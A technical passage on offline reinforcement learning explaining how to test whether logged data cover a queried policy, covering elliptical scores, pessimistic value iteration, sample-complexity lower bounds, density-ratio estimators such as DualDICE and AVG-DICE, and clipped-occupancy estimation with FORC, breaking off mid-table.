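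With other features, the score still behaves like the inverse square root of a count. If q is the squared score of a pair, one more record of that pair changes q to q/(1 + q), so 1/q rises by 1. A score of 0.1 means that the log determines the prediction at that pair about as well as 100 direct records would. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) connects this to Bayesian linear regression. If outcomes have noise of variance 1, the regression weights have posterior covariance Λ⁻¹, so q is the remaining variance of the predicted outcome.

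The score also depends on λ and on the scale of the features. If a pair's features lie entirely in an unlogged direction, its score is their length divided by √λ. With a length of 0.03 and a λ of 1, the score is 0.03, lower than that of the well-documented safe action. Scaling the features to lengths near 1 avoids the most extreme cases. Another precaution is to repeat the calculation with a smaller λ. Dividing λ by 100 multiplies the score of an unlogged direction by ten, but the score of the risky action, which has some records, only rises from 0.30 to 0.32.

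### A gap that features can fill

For example, a log of room temperatures might contain 100 records with a heater and a fan both off, 100 with only the heater on, and 100 with only the fan on. The queried policy switches both on. The log has no records of that combination, so the combination's density ratio is infinite.

An additive model assumes that each device changes the temperature by the same amount whether or not the other is running. Its features are a constant 1, a 1 if the heater is on, and a 1 if the fan is on. The features of the untried combination are then a sum of logged ones:

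(1, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 0).

The model therefore predicts the heater average plus the fan average minus the average with both off. With unit noise, each average has a variance of 1/100, so the prediction has a variance of 0.03 and the score is about 0.17. Including λ = 1 hardly changes this. The 300 records of other settings predict the combination about as precisely as 34 records of the combination itself would.

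Now suppose that the heater alone warms the room by 5 degrees and the fan alone cools it by 1 degree, but running both trips a circuit breaker and leaves the temperature unchanged. The model predicts a rise of 4 degrees. Its three weights fit the three logged averages exactly, so the problem doesn't show up in the errors on the log. More data of the same kind would make the score more misleading, because with 10,000 records of each setting it falls to 0.017 while the prediction is still wrong by 4 degrees.

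An analyst who suspects an interaction can add a fourth feature that equals 1 only when both devices are on. Every record has a 0 there, so the score of the combination rises to about 1.01 with λ = 1 and about 10 with λ = 0.01, even though the log has not changed. The elliptical score measures how precisely the data determine a prediction if the model is right. Evidence for leaving out the interaction has to come from elsewhere, such as a wiring diagram or a few trials with both devices on.

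### From single pairs to a policy

The analyst can define the known region K by a threshold on the elliptical score instead of a minimum count. In the running example, a threshold of 0.1 keeps the safe action and excludes the risky one, as a minimum of 100 records did. The analyst can then estimate the exit probability by simulation as before. But the error bound requires a limit on the model's error inside K, and a low score provides one only if the features are adequate.

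With linear features, it is also possible to score a whole policy without simulation. Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, compare a policy's distribution p with the data distribution d_D through a restricted χ² divergence:

χ²_F(p, d_D) = max over f in F of (E_p[f])² / E_{d_D}[f²] − 1.

The maximum is reached by a function in the class F that averages far from zero under the policy but stays close to zero on the data. Adding such a function to an estimate would barely change the fit to the data but would greatly change the policy's estimated value. If F contains all functions, the divergence is the ordinary Pearson χ² divergence. If F is a linear class, one plus the divergence is the mean-feature measure defined earlier.

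At the second step of the running example, one plus the divergence is 1,000 if functions in F can give the risky and safe actions different values. It drops to 20 if they must give both actions the same value, because any record at B then counts, whichever action it contains.

A large log can also contain little information about the relevant direction. Duan and Wang give an example with a high-value state and a low-value state. Under the queried policy, their features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the behaviour policy's actions produce (z, 1 − z) and (1 − z, z). The queried policy starts in the high-value state and stays there, and one plus the divergence is 1 + 1/(2z − 1)². At z = 0.9 this is about 2.6. At z = 0.51 it is 2,501, because every record contains nearly equal amounts of both features, which makes them hard to tell apart.

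Duan and Wang show that the error of a standard regression estimate is of order H²√((1 + χ²_F)/n) for large n. Here H is the horizon, and p gives more weight to early steps. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no other estimator can do much better on every process close to the true one. The upper bound assumes that the reward is in F and that averaging any function in F over the policy's next step gives another function in F. These conditions imply Bellman completeness.

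The divergence involves the policy's average features, which the analyst doesn't know. Duan and Wang estimate them step by step:

1. Average φ over the starting states and the queried policy's actions there. Call the result ν_0.
2. For each logged next state s′, compute φ^π(s′), the average of φ over the actions that the queried policy would take in s′. The action that the behaviour policy took there is irrelevant.
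3. Fit a linear map from current features to these next-step features by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. The solution is M̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i φ^π(s′_i)ᵀ.
4. Apply the map repeatedly, so that the estimated average after h steps is ν̂_hᵀ = ν_0ᵀ M̂^h, and compute the score √(ν̂_hᵀΛ⁻¹ν̂_h) for each step.

These propagated scores lead to a confidence bound that requires no unknown quantity. For steps 0 to H − 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

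|estimated value − true value| ≤ B · Σ_h (H − h) √(ν̂_hᵀΛ⁻¹ν̂_h).

The weight H − h is the largest reward that the policy could still collect from step h onwards. The factor B is

√(2λ)·ω + 2√(2d · ln(1 + n/(λd)) · L) + 4L/3, with L = ln(3n²H/δ),

where ω is the length of the longest weight vector whose function stays between 0 and 1. The bound doesn't require independent records. It also holds for a single long run under a behaviour policy that changed over time.

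The bound is too loose to be useful for small problems. If going left in the running example leads to a state with a single action, there are five state-action pairs and 20,000 records. At 95% confidence, B is about 126. The weighted scores of the queried policy add up to 0.39, which gives an error bound of about 49, although the total reward can't exceed 2. For the policy that takes the safe action, the sum is 0.13 and the bound is about 17. The scores still rank the two policies sensibly, but an analyst who needs a usable margin of error would need a log hundreds of thousands of times as large, or a different method.

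Averaging features can also hide a gap in the data. For example, suppose a policy visits 100 pairs equally often at some step, with one-hot features and 99 records of each pair. Each pair scores 0.1, but the average feature vector scores only 0.01 because errors at different pairs largely cancel. If one pair has no records, its score is 1, but the score of the average rises only to 0.014. The highest score in each simulated run is a better check for someone worried about what happens at the unlogged pair.

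### Misleading scores after an uncovered step

Ridge regression sets weights to zero in directions that the data lack. This is a problem for propagated scores, which can drop to zero after the policy takes an action missing from the log. In the variant of the running example with three steps per episode and no risky actions in the log, the queried policy goes right, takes the risky action, and then continues from wherever that leads. With one-hot features and λ = 1, its propagated scores are about 0.045 at the first step, 1.00 at the second and 0 at the third.

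The third score is zero because the map was fitted without any records of the risky action. It therefore predicts a next feature vector of zero, which scores zero whatever the log contains. A score of zero would normally mean perfect coverage. Averaging over steps makes the problem worse, because if the episode had 50 steps, the average score would be about 0.02, lower than the score of the safe action.

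With one-hot features, the coordinates of ν̂_h are estimated probabilities and should add up to 1, so a sum below 1 is a simple warning. In this example, the sums are 1, then 0.998, then 0. But the warning can fail if the features include a separate constant, as in the additive model of the heater and fan. If the log contained no records with the fan on, ridge regression would give the fan no effect, and the predicted next state would be the same as with the fan off. Its features would look normal, and the later scores would be low.

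Analysts should therefore inspect the scores in order, report the first step whose score exceeds the threshold, and treat all later steps as unassessed. Duan and Wang's total bound doesn't have this problem under its own assumptions, because it multiplies the high score at the uncovered step by all the remaining reward, which allows for anything that might happen afterwards.

### Pessimistic value iteration

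Someone searching for a good policy can build the elliptical score into the search. Pessimistic value iteration, which Jin and colleagues analyse, works backwards from the last step, with a separate Λ for each step. It repeats four operations:

1. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the reward plus the estimated value of the next state from the features φ(s, a).
2. Subtract a penalty of β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) from the prediction.
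3. Restrict the result to the range of rewards that are still possible.
4. Choose the action with the highest result in each state, and use that result as the state's value in the regression for the preceding step.

To evaluate a given policy pessimistically, the analyst lets that policy choose the actions in the fourth operation.

Suppose all ten risky actions in the running example earned a reward of 1, while the safe action earned 0.8 on average. Ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts about 0.91 for the risky action and 0.80 for the safe one, so a search without penalties picks the risky action. With β = 1, the penalized values are 0.61 for the risky action and 0.75 for the safe one, so the search picks the safe action.

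The penalty deals with an error that arises because the search uses the same data to estimate values and to choose among them. If 100 actions are all worth 0, and the log contains one trial of each with unit noise, the best observed reward will be about 2.5 on average. Jin and colleagues call this error spurious correlation and distinguish it from the intrinsic uncertainty about the best policy, which no method can remove.

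If the penalty exceeds the regression error at every pair, the chosen policy's value is below the best policy's by at most 2β times the expected sum of the scores the best policy would encounter. Jin and colleagues also prove that every method has some process and log on which its expected shortfall is at least a constant times the same sum. In the worst case, therefore, the upper bound can be improved only in β and constant factors.

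The guarantee requires a linear Markov decision process, where transition probabilities and average rewards are linear in the known features. Every backward step then gives a linear function, so Bellman completeness holds. The guarantee also requires β = c·dH·√ln(2dHK/ξ), where K is the number of episodes, ξ is the allowed failure probability and c is an unspecified constant. In the running example, β is about 39c. If c is 1, the penalty on the safe action is about 1.8, which exceeds the reward still available, so the method values both actions at 0 and gives no basis for choosing between them. A smaller β makes the method usable here, but the theorem no longer applies.

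It is easier to overlook the requirement that, given the recorded state and action, the logged rewards and next states come from the same process that the policy will face. Jin and colleagues call such data compliant, and they allow the behaviour policy to choose actions in any way, even adversarially. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) describes common situations in which data are not compliant. For example, unrecorded road conditions may affect both a driver's decision to brake and the chance of an accident. The log would then associate braking with accidents, and collecting more records of the same kind would not correct this.

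The elliptical score cannot detect faulty rewards or next states, because it depends only on the logged states and actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if an adversary can alter a share ε of the records, an error of order dHε is unavoidable in the worst case, because the adversary may concentrate all the changes on the state-action pair with the fewest records. In the running example, altering ten of the 20,000 records (0.05%) is enough to falsify all the data on the risky action.

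The score also doesn't account for how noisy the outcomes are. Ten records of an action that always has the same result are more informative than ten records of an unpredictable one, yet both actions score 0.30. In *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022) weight each record by the inverse of the estimated variance of the next state's value. With one-hot features, this improves the error bound's dependence on the horizon from H² to H^{3/2}. They assume that the log covers every feature direction. If it doesn't, they restrict the method to the covered directions, which leaves an error that more data of the same kind can't remove.

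### Good coverage without a reliable estimate

Covering every feature direction is enough for ordinary linear regression but not for sequences of decisions. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that every policy's value function is linear in the features and that the log covers all d feature directions as evenly as possible. They show that any method still needs on the order of (d/2)^H records in the worst case to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error, where H is the number of steps. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is about 10 billion records. A log of a million records per step would give every pair a score below 0.005, but it would contain only 10 million records in total.

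Errors can grow at each step even when the policy visits only pairs with low scores. Suppose the log contains ten pairs whose features are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the policy visits an unlogged pair whose features are the sum of those vectors divided by √10. That feature vector also has length 1, so the unlogged pair has the same low score as the logged ones. But if the ten logged pairs have equal values, linearity makes the unlogged pair's value √10 times as large, and any error shared by their estimates grows by the same factor. If each logged pair leads to another such unlogged pair at the next step, the factor applies again, and after ten steps it reaches 100,000. An average reward of 0.00001 at the end then changes the value at the start by 1, and distinguishing that reward from 0 takes about 10 billion records if the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

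Wang and colleagues name two remedies, a data distribution close to the queried policy's and a stronger condition on the features, such as Bellman completeness. In the example, the unlogged pairs have an infinite density ratio, but even with a small concentrability coefficient, realizability is not enough.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* with a construction in which the coefficient is at most 16 for every policy. The class F has only two functions, and one of them is the exact value function of every policy. Any method still needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which is practically unlimited if the states are images.

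The construction starts with a choice. One action leads to a known reward of about 3/8 per step. The other leads to one of many middle states, which in turn lead to X (reward 1) or Y (reward 0). Only a hidden subset of the middle states is reachable. The log, however, samples all of them equally, and the unreachable ones lead to Y or to a further state, Z. There are two possible versions of this environment:

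| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged share of middle states leading to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Logged share leading to Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Logged share leading to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The second action is worth about 1/4 per step in version 1 and 1/2 in version 2, so the better action depends on the version. The overall frequencies in the log are the same in both. An analyst could tell the versions apart only from repeated records of the same middle state, which are rare when there are many states. The log contains no records that start in Z, where the rewards would show which version is true.

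Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage, because the log includes states that no policy can reach. They prove a similar result for logs that come from actual policies, although the required number of records is then limited by terms exponential in the coefficient and in the effective horizon. Both results concern finding a good policy. Foster and colleagues extend the first to policy evaluation, since an accurate estimate for the policy that takes the second action would reveal which version is true.

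Bellman completeness rules out Foster and colleagues' construction, but it isn't always enough when the log covers only the best policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) studies methods that approximate only Q\*, the value function of the best policy. In its counterexample, Bellman completeness holds, F contains Q\*, and the coefficient of the best policy is at most 2.

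The learner first chooses between two actions whose average rewards differ by a small amount Δ. The better action leads through one group of middle states to a final state where the logged action earns 1. The other leads through a second group to a final state where the logged action earns 0. In that second final state, one unlogged action would earn 1 and another would earn −2, but the log doesn't show which is which. Because the best action in either final state earns 1, Q* is 1 at every middle state and can't be used to tell the groups apart. The learner can only guess which first action is better until it can detect the difference Δ, which takes about 1/Δ² records, or finds the same middle state in two kinds of record. A wrong guess lowers the total reward by about 1, even if Δ is 0.001.

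The log covers both possible first actions followed by the logged final action. But the analyst lacks a function class that can represent the values of those policies, since these values depend on the hidden groups. A function class chosen for finding the best policy may thus be inadequate for evaluating a particular one.

### Testing the added assumptions

Bellman completeness restores the guarantee for a single queried policy with good coverage, and linear features make it partly testable. Completeness holds if the average reward and the expected next-step value of each feature are linear in the current features. Checking this takes d + 1 regressions, one for the reward and one for each of the d features. The analyst can fit each regression with the original features, refit it with extra features such as squares and products, and compare the errors on held-out records. If the extra features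 clearly reduce the error, that is evidence against completeness.

A lack of improvement is weaker evidence, because the comparison includes only logged pairs. The heater-and-fan log would pass, and so would the log with ten perpendicular feature vectors, which a linear function fits perfectly whatever the outcomes are. In the second case, the propagated features give a warning, although the elliptical scores of individual pairs would stay low. The propagated features' estimated length grows from 1 to √10 after one step and to 10 after two, but an average of vectors of length 1 can't be longer than 1. If propagated features are longer than every real feature vector, the linear prediction is wrong or very noisy, and either is a reason to reject the value estimate.

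Another remedy, a method by Xie and Jiang that Foster and colleagues cite, replaces completeness with stricter coverage. It requires only realizability, provided that no state is much more likely to follow any state-action pair than to appear in the data as the start of a record. The analyst can look for violations by comparing the states where records end with the states where they start. For example, in Foster and colleagues' construction, about 19% of records end in Z and none start there. But the condition also applies to transitions from state-action pairs that aren't in the log, which this comparison can't check.

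Storing whole episodes instead of separate transitions also helps. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) proves that complete episodes, a bounded concentrability coefficient and linear value functions for all policies are enough to learn a good policy from a reasonable number of records. It is easy to verify that the log contains complete episodes, but hard to verify that every policy's value function is linear. If only the queried policy's value function is linear, evaluating that policy can still take a number of records exponential in the horizon.

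For methods based on Q*, Liu and colleagues show that Bellman completeness is enough if the best action in every state beats the second best by a clear margin. An analyst who trusts that F contains Q* can calculate this margin for every function in F that is consistent with the log, and the smallest result is a lower limit on the true margin. However, the analyst can't confirm from the log that F contains Q*. Alternatively, penalizing policies for departing from a reference policy also restores the guarantee under completeness. This requires no test, but the method then finds the best policy for the penalized objective, which may not be the best for the original reward.

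## Testing coverage with density ratios

The elliptical score relies on assumptions about how outcomes vary with the chosen features. Estimating the density ratio d_π/d_D directly avoids some of these assumptions. But the analyst has no samples from d_π, and most methods that work without them assume that the data cover the queried policy, which is what the analyst wants to test.

### Weighting whole episodes

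Importance sampling gives each logged episode a weight so that the log can stand in for episodes of the queried policy. The weight is the probability of the episode's actions under the queried policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy π_b:

w = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t).

Each trajectory's weight is its probability under the queried policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The transition probabilities cancel because both policies run in the same environment. The average of weight times total reward is an unbiased estimate of the queried policy's value, as long as the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the queried policy takes.

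In the running example, an episode that goes right and then includes the risky action has a weight of (1/0.05) × (1/0.02) = 1,000. Every other episode has a weight of 0. The effective sample size is the number of direct samples from the queried policy that would be worth as much as the weighted log. The usual formula is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

If k episodes share the same weight and the rest have zero weight, n_eff equals k. The log has 10,000 episodes, but only about ten are risky, so n_eff is about 10. In a large log, n_eff is close to n divided by the average squared weight. Here the average squared weight is 1,000, which also gives an n_eff of about 10.

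Small differences between policies compound over long episodes. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the queried policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared probability ratio is only 1.04 for one step, but these averages multiply across steps, reaching about 50 after 100 steps and 2,550 after 200. A log of 10,000 episodes then has an effective sample size of about 200 for 100-step episodes and 4 for 200-step episodes. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) is named after this effect.

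The effective sample size does not reflect episodes missing from the log. For example, the behaviour policy might never take the risky action, while a new queried policy goes right and then takes it 10% of the time. The roughly 500 episodes that go right and then take the safe action each get weight 20 × 0.9 = 18, so n_eff is about 500, which looks adequate.

The average weight is more informative. It should be close to 1 if the data cover the policy, but here it is 500 × 18 / 10,000 = 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.04. The shortfall of 0.1 is the probability that the policy takes the unlogged action. Analysts often divide the weights by their sum to reduce noise, which hides this shortfall.

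### Weighting single steps

An episode weight counts only records whose whole history matches the queried policy, so it discards many that are useful under the Markov assumption.

Suppose going left in the running example also leads to B half the time. The behaviour policy then reaches B with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, and the log contains about 105 risky actions instead of ten. The density ratio at the risky action falls from 1,000 to 1/(0.525 × 0.02), or about 95. Episode weights don't change, because an episode that went left still has a weight of 0, so weighting by episode uses only ten of the 105 relevant records.

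Liu and colleagues show that the occupancy ratio at a state-action pair is the average of the episode weights over all logged visits to that pair. Here about ten of the 105 visits have a weight of 1,000 and the others have 0, which again gives an average of about 95. Averaging removes the variation that comes from differences in history.

Weighting individual steps instead of whole episodes can greatly increase the effective sample size. In one of their examples, the states form a circle, the behaviour policy usually moves clockwise, and the queried policy moves counterclockwise with the same probability. Both visit all states equally often in the long run, so the state ratio is 1 everywhere and only the ratio for the current action remains. If each policy moves in its usual direction 60% of the time, 10,000 episodes of 100 steps have an effective sample size of about 0.002 episodes when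 weighted as whole episodes, but about 860,000 steps when weighted step by step. More generally, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, notes that the ratio of long-run occupancies does not grow with the horizon if the influence of the starting state fades quickly enough.

### Estimating the ratio without samples from the policy

Standard methods for estimating the ratio of two distributions need samples from both. To do without samples from the queried policy, an analyst can use the flow equation, which every occupancy must satisfy:

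d_π(s′) = (1 − γ) d_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} d_π(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

Here d_0 is the distribution of starting states. The equation balances the time spent in s′ against the probability of starting there or arriving from another state. Replacing d_π(s) with w(s)d_D(s) gives an equation for the unknown state ratio w, and the terms of this equation are averages over the log.

In a large state space, few records end in exactly the same s′, so an analyst can't check the equation state by state. Liu and colleagues check it with test functions f, which pool many states:

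L(w, f) = γ E_D[(w(s) π(a | s)/π_b(a | s) − w(s′)) f(s′)] + (1 − γ) E_0[(1 − w(s)) f(s)].

E_D averages over the log, with less weight on later steps, and E_0 averages over starting states. If f is 1 in some region and 0 elsewhere, L measures the difference between the weight that flows into the region and the weight that w assigns to it. The true ratio makes L zero for every f. The method therefore minimizes, with respect to w, the largest value of L(w, f)² over a class of test functions. This class could be a neural network or a set of smooth functions for which the maximum has a closed form.

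The choice of test functions determines what a small loss guarantees. If f is the policy's value function, L equals the error in the estimated value, so a class that contains it is enough for estimating value. To guarantee an accurate ratio at a particular state, the class must contain a function equal to the expected future visits to that state divided by the state's probability in the data. This function is very large for a rarely logged state, so a class of bounded or smooth functions gives the weakest guarantee on the ratio where coverage is worst.

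Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi with 2,000 states, a pendulum and a traffic simulator. On the taxi task, it was almost as accurate as running the queried policy directly, and its accuracy improved with longer episodes while that of episode weighting got worse. The estimated occupancy of each taxi state also closely matched the true one. But the behaviour policy was a mixture of the queried policy and a slightly less trained version of it (950 iterations instead of 1,000), so the experiment provides little evidence about how the method performs when coverage is poor.

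The loss requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which many logs don't record. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) avoids them by using a different objective, which it derives in three steps.

1. For any state-action pair, ½d_D x² − d_π x is smallest at x = d_π/d_D. The function x that minimizes ½E_D[x²] − E_π[x] is therefore the density ratio.
2. The second average is over the queried policy's occupancy, which is unknown. Nachum and colleagues write x(s, a) as ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)], where the queried policy chooses a′. Along a run of the policy, all terms after the first cancel, and E_π[x] becomes (1 − γ)E_0[ν(s_0, a_0)]. This needs only starting states and the policy's actions there.
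3. The squared term now contains an average over next states, but each record shows only one next state. A second function, ζ, removes the square:

min_ν max_ζ E_D[(ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′)) ζ(s, a) − ½ζ(s, a)²] − (1 − γ) E_0[ν(s_0, a_0)].

At the solution, ζ is the density ratio. On the taxi task, Nachum and colleagues could solve the objective exactly, and they found DualDICE about as accurate as an earlier method based on the flow equation. With neural networks, DualDICE gave stable estimates of average reward on a pole-balancing task and a simulated robot arm. The earlier method did poorly on both, and on the arm it was too unstable to learn anything.

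Che, Chan and colleagues (2025) return to averaging episode weights in *AVG-DICE*. Let ρ_t be the product of action ratios before step t, and let ℓ be the average episode length. Their estimate of the ratio at state s is ℓ(1 − γ) times the average of γ^t ρ_t over all logged visits to s. In the modified example, without discounting, about 500 of the 5,250 visits to B have a weight of 20 and the rest have a weight of 0. The estimate is therefore about 1.9, which matches the true ratio of 1/0.525.

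When states rarely repeat, they fit a function g by regression, minimizing the average of

½(g(s_t) − γ^t ρ_t)²,

plus one penalty on large parameters and another on ratios whose average over the log differs from 1. The estimated ratio is then ℓ(1 − γ)g(s). This is simpler than searching for two functions at once, but it brings back the products of action ratios. The average square of γ^t ρ_t keeps growing with t if the average squared ratio for one step exceeds 1/γ². That limit is about 1.11 at γ = 0.95 and 1.02 at γ = 0.99, so the earlier policy with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 is below the first limit and above the second.

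Che and colleagues tested AVG-DICE on control tasks and simulated robots. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, it estimated the policy's value more accurately than its competitors on most tasks. But they had tuned it for that value, and with other discount factors it was less accurate than two of the alternatives on a walking robot. They also found that most earlier ratio estimators were less accurate than a standard method that learns the value function without correcting for the difference in state distributions.

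These comparisons mainly concern the estimated value, which can be accurate even when the estimated ratio is not. For example, if the reward is the same everywhere, any weights that average 1 give the right value. Judging coverage requires the ratio itself, and there is much less evidence on how accurately it is estimated.

### Assuming the coverage to be tested

All three methods assume that the ratio exists. Liu and colleagues require the data to include every state, and Nachum and colleagues require the ratio to stay below some finite constant. Che and colleagues require the data to include every state that the queried policy visits, and they note that all estimators of this kind require this. It is therefore circular to use such an estimate to show that the data cover the policy.

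Suppose the log in the running example contains no risky actions. In DualDICE, raising ν at the risky action, and raising it by γ times as much at the first step, lowers the objective without changing the fit to any logged record. The objective can fall without limit, so no exact solution exists. A network with bounded outputs will still return a ratio for each logged pair, and these ratios can be close to 20 for going right and 0 for the safe action. An analyst who looked only at the largest estimate might conclude that C_π is 20 when it is infinite.

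Restricting the test functions can make the loss zero even when no exact solution exists. For example, if every test function gives the risky and safe actions at B the same value, a weight of 20 on the safe records satisfies all the constraints at the second step. The weights also average 1, and the loss is zero.

Conventions for undefined ratios can also hide the gap. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) sets the ratio to 0 wherever the data have zero density, to prevent extrapolation. This is a reasonable way to restrict a learning method, but it makes an unlogged pair look like one the policy never visits.

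The simplest diagnostic that can expose these failures is the average weight before any normalization. With no risky actions in the log and both steps pooled, going right has a probability of 0.025 in the data and a ratio of 20, so the average weight is 0.5, which means half of the policy's occupancy is missing. An estimator that forces the average to 1 would double the weights. The survey describes one such method, GenDICE, which includes normalization as a constraint, and the second penalty in AVG-DICE has a similar effect.

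The tail of the weights shows how few records support the estimate. The analyst can measure what share of the total weight the largest 1% of weights hold, and how much the estimate changes without them. In the original log, about ten episodes include the risky action, and these 0.1% of episodes hold all the weight. A light tail is only weak evidence of coverage, because a bounded or smooth function class produces light tails regardless of the data.

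Another diagnostic uses test functions that played no part in fitting the weights. For any function f of states and actions, the true ratio satisfies

E_D[w(s, a) f(s, a)] = (1 − γ) E_0[f(s, π)] + γ E_D[w(s, a) f(s′, π)],

where f(s, π) is the average of f over the queried policy's actions in s. The analyst can calculate both sides on held-out records. If f is 1 for the risky action at B and 0 elsewhere, the left side is 0 because the log has no such record. The right side is positive because logged episodes reach B and the policy would take the risky action there.

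A good choice of f picks out actions that the policy would take in logged next states but that rarely appear in the log. The check works only up to the first gap in coverage, because the log has no next states for unlogged actions.

The analyst can also refit the ratio with larger function classes. If raising the upper limit on w from 10 to 100 and then to 1,000 increases the largest estimate each time, the limit is determining the result. If the fit is sound, the loss should also stay near zero with richer test functions. Stable results are encouraging, but all the classes compared may miss the same problem.

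### A ratio that always exists

*Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (Huang, Chen and Jiang, 2023) avoids assuming coverage by estimating a recursively clipped occupancy instead of the queried policy's full occupancy. At each step, the method removes the part of the occupancy that the data support too weakly and follows only the rest.

It requires a state threshold C_s and an action threshold C_a, which may differ from step to step. The clipped occupancy d̄_0 equals the distribution of starting states d_0. Each later step follows from the one before:

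d̄_h(s′) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) · min(π(a | s), C_a π_b(a | s)) · min(d̄_{h−1}(s), C_s d_D(s)),

where π, π_b and d_D are those of step h − 1. The second minimum limits the occupancy of a state to C_s times its probability in the data. The first limits the probability of an action to C_a times its probability under the behaviour policy. What these limits cut off disappears from all later steps, so the clipped occupancies usually add up to less than 1.

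The clipped occupancy never exceeds the true one, by induction on the step h. The two are equal at the start. If d̄_{h−1} is at most d_{h−1} in every state, taking the two minimums cannot increase it, and moving both occupancies one step forward with the same non-negative transition probabilities preserves the order. If the policy's state and action ratios never exceed the thresholds, no clipping occurs and the two occupancies are identical.

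In the running example, with all thresholds at 10, the calculation is as follows.

1. The probability of going right falls from 1 to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.
2. The clipped occupancy of B is therefore 0.5. The state limit is also 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so it removes nothing more.
3. The probability of the risky action falls from 1 to 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, which leaves a mass of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

With thresholds of 50, the limits are 2.5 for going right, 2.5 for state B and 1 for the risky action. None is below the true value, so all the mass remains. If the log contained no risky actions, the final mass would be 0 at any finite threshold.

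### From clipped mass to a coverage test

Because the clipped occupancy is nowhere above the true one, the total difference between them is 1 minus the sum of the clipped occupancies. This is the missing mass at step h:

m_h = 1 − Σ_s d̄_h(s).

Suppose the absolute differences between an estimate d̂_h and d̄_h, summed over all states, total at most ε. The sums of d̂_h and d̄_h then differ by at most ε, so 1 − Σ_s d̂_h(s) is within ε of the missing mass. The analyst can accept the policy if this estimate plus ε is below a chosen tolerance at every step, including for the state that follows the last action. For example, if the estimated missing mass is 0.02 and ε is 0.05, the true missing mass is at most 0.07.

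The test handles rare gaps better than C_π does, because an unlogged pair that the policy visits once in a million episodes adds only 0.000001 to the missing mass. The missing mass is also a probability, so a tolerance for it is easier to choose than a cut-off for C_π.

Like the exit probability, the missing mass doesn't fall when the policy returns to well-covered states. If the thresholds are high enough to remove only pairs with zero probability in the data, the final missing mass is the probability that the policy ever visits one of those pairs.

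The estimate must not be rescaled to sum to 1, partly because rescaling destroys pessimism, as Huang and colleagues point out. If rewards are non-negative, the clipped occupancies without rescaling give the kind of lower bound on value that pessimism needs.

### Estimating the clipped occupancy

The recursion contains the unknown transition probabilities, so Huang and colleagues estimate the clipped occupancy from the log with the FORC algorithm (Fitted Occupancy Iteration with Clipping). FORC starts from the known distribution of starting states and works through each step h in turn.

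1. It divides the records of step h − 1 at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, it fits two distributions by maximum likelihood, one for the states where the records start and one for the states where they end.
3. It calculates a clipped weight for each record in the second part. This is the clipped state ratio from the previous step multiplied by the clipped action ratio.
4. It fits a function ŵ_h that predicts this weight from the next state, using least squares.
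5. It multiplies ŵ_h by the fitted distribution of next states to get d̂_h.

The regression works because its best prediction at a state is the average weight of the records that end there. In the modified example with thresholds of 50, about 500 records ending at B have a weight of 20 and about 4,750 have a weight of 0, so the average is 1.9. Multiplying this by B's share of next states, 0.525, gives 1, the queried policy's true probability of being at B. Predicting the occupancy instead of the ratio would fail because the result would also depend on how often the data contain each earlier state.

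The guarantee applies to low-rank Markov decision processes, in which the transition probability is a product of two vectors of length d:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ μ(s′).

Pessimistic value iteration uses the features φ of the current state and action, whereas FORC uses the density features μ of the next state. The analyst must know these density features or, under further conditions, FORC can learn them from the log. For instance, a machine might have d hidden conditions, each with a known distribution of sensor readings. Under any policy, the distribution of readings at the next step is then a weighted sum of these d distributions. Every function that FORC must learn is therefore a ratio of two such sums, so FORC needs no separate completeness assumption.

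With probability at least 1 − δ, every d̂_h is within ε of d̄_h if the number of episodes is of order

d H (Σ_h C_s C_a)² log(1/δ) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The bound contains no coverage coefficient. Poor coverage increases the missing mass but not the error in estimating it. The estimation errors add up over the horizon instead of multiplying.

The constants in the proof are too large for direct use. In the running example, the lowest thresholds that keep all the mass are 1 for the starting state, 20 for going right, 20 for B and 50 for the risky action. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and two density features, the proof requires more than 10^15 records per step. An analyst would need to estimate the error another way, for example by repeating the calculation on resampled episodes.

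### Choosing the thresholds

Higher thresholds keep more of the policy's occupancy but allow larger weights, which make the estimate noisier. In the running example, the analyst can estimate the final mass by averaging the clipped weights of the 10,000 episodes. The table uses the same threshold for states and actions.

| Threshold | Mass kept | Missing mass | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 0.008 |
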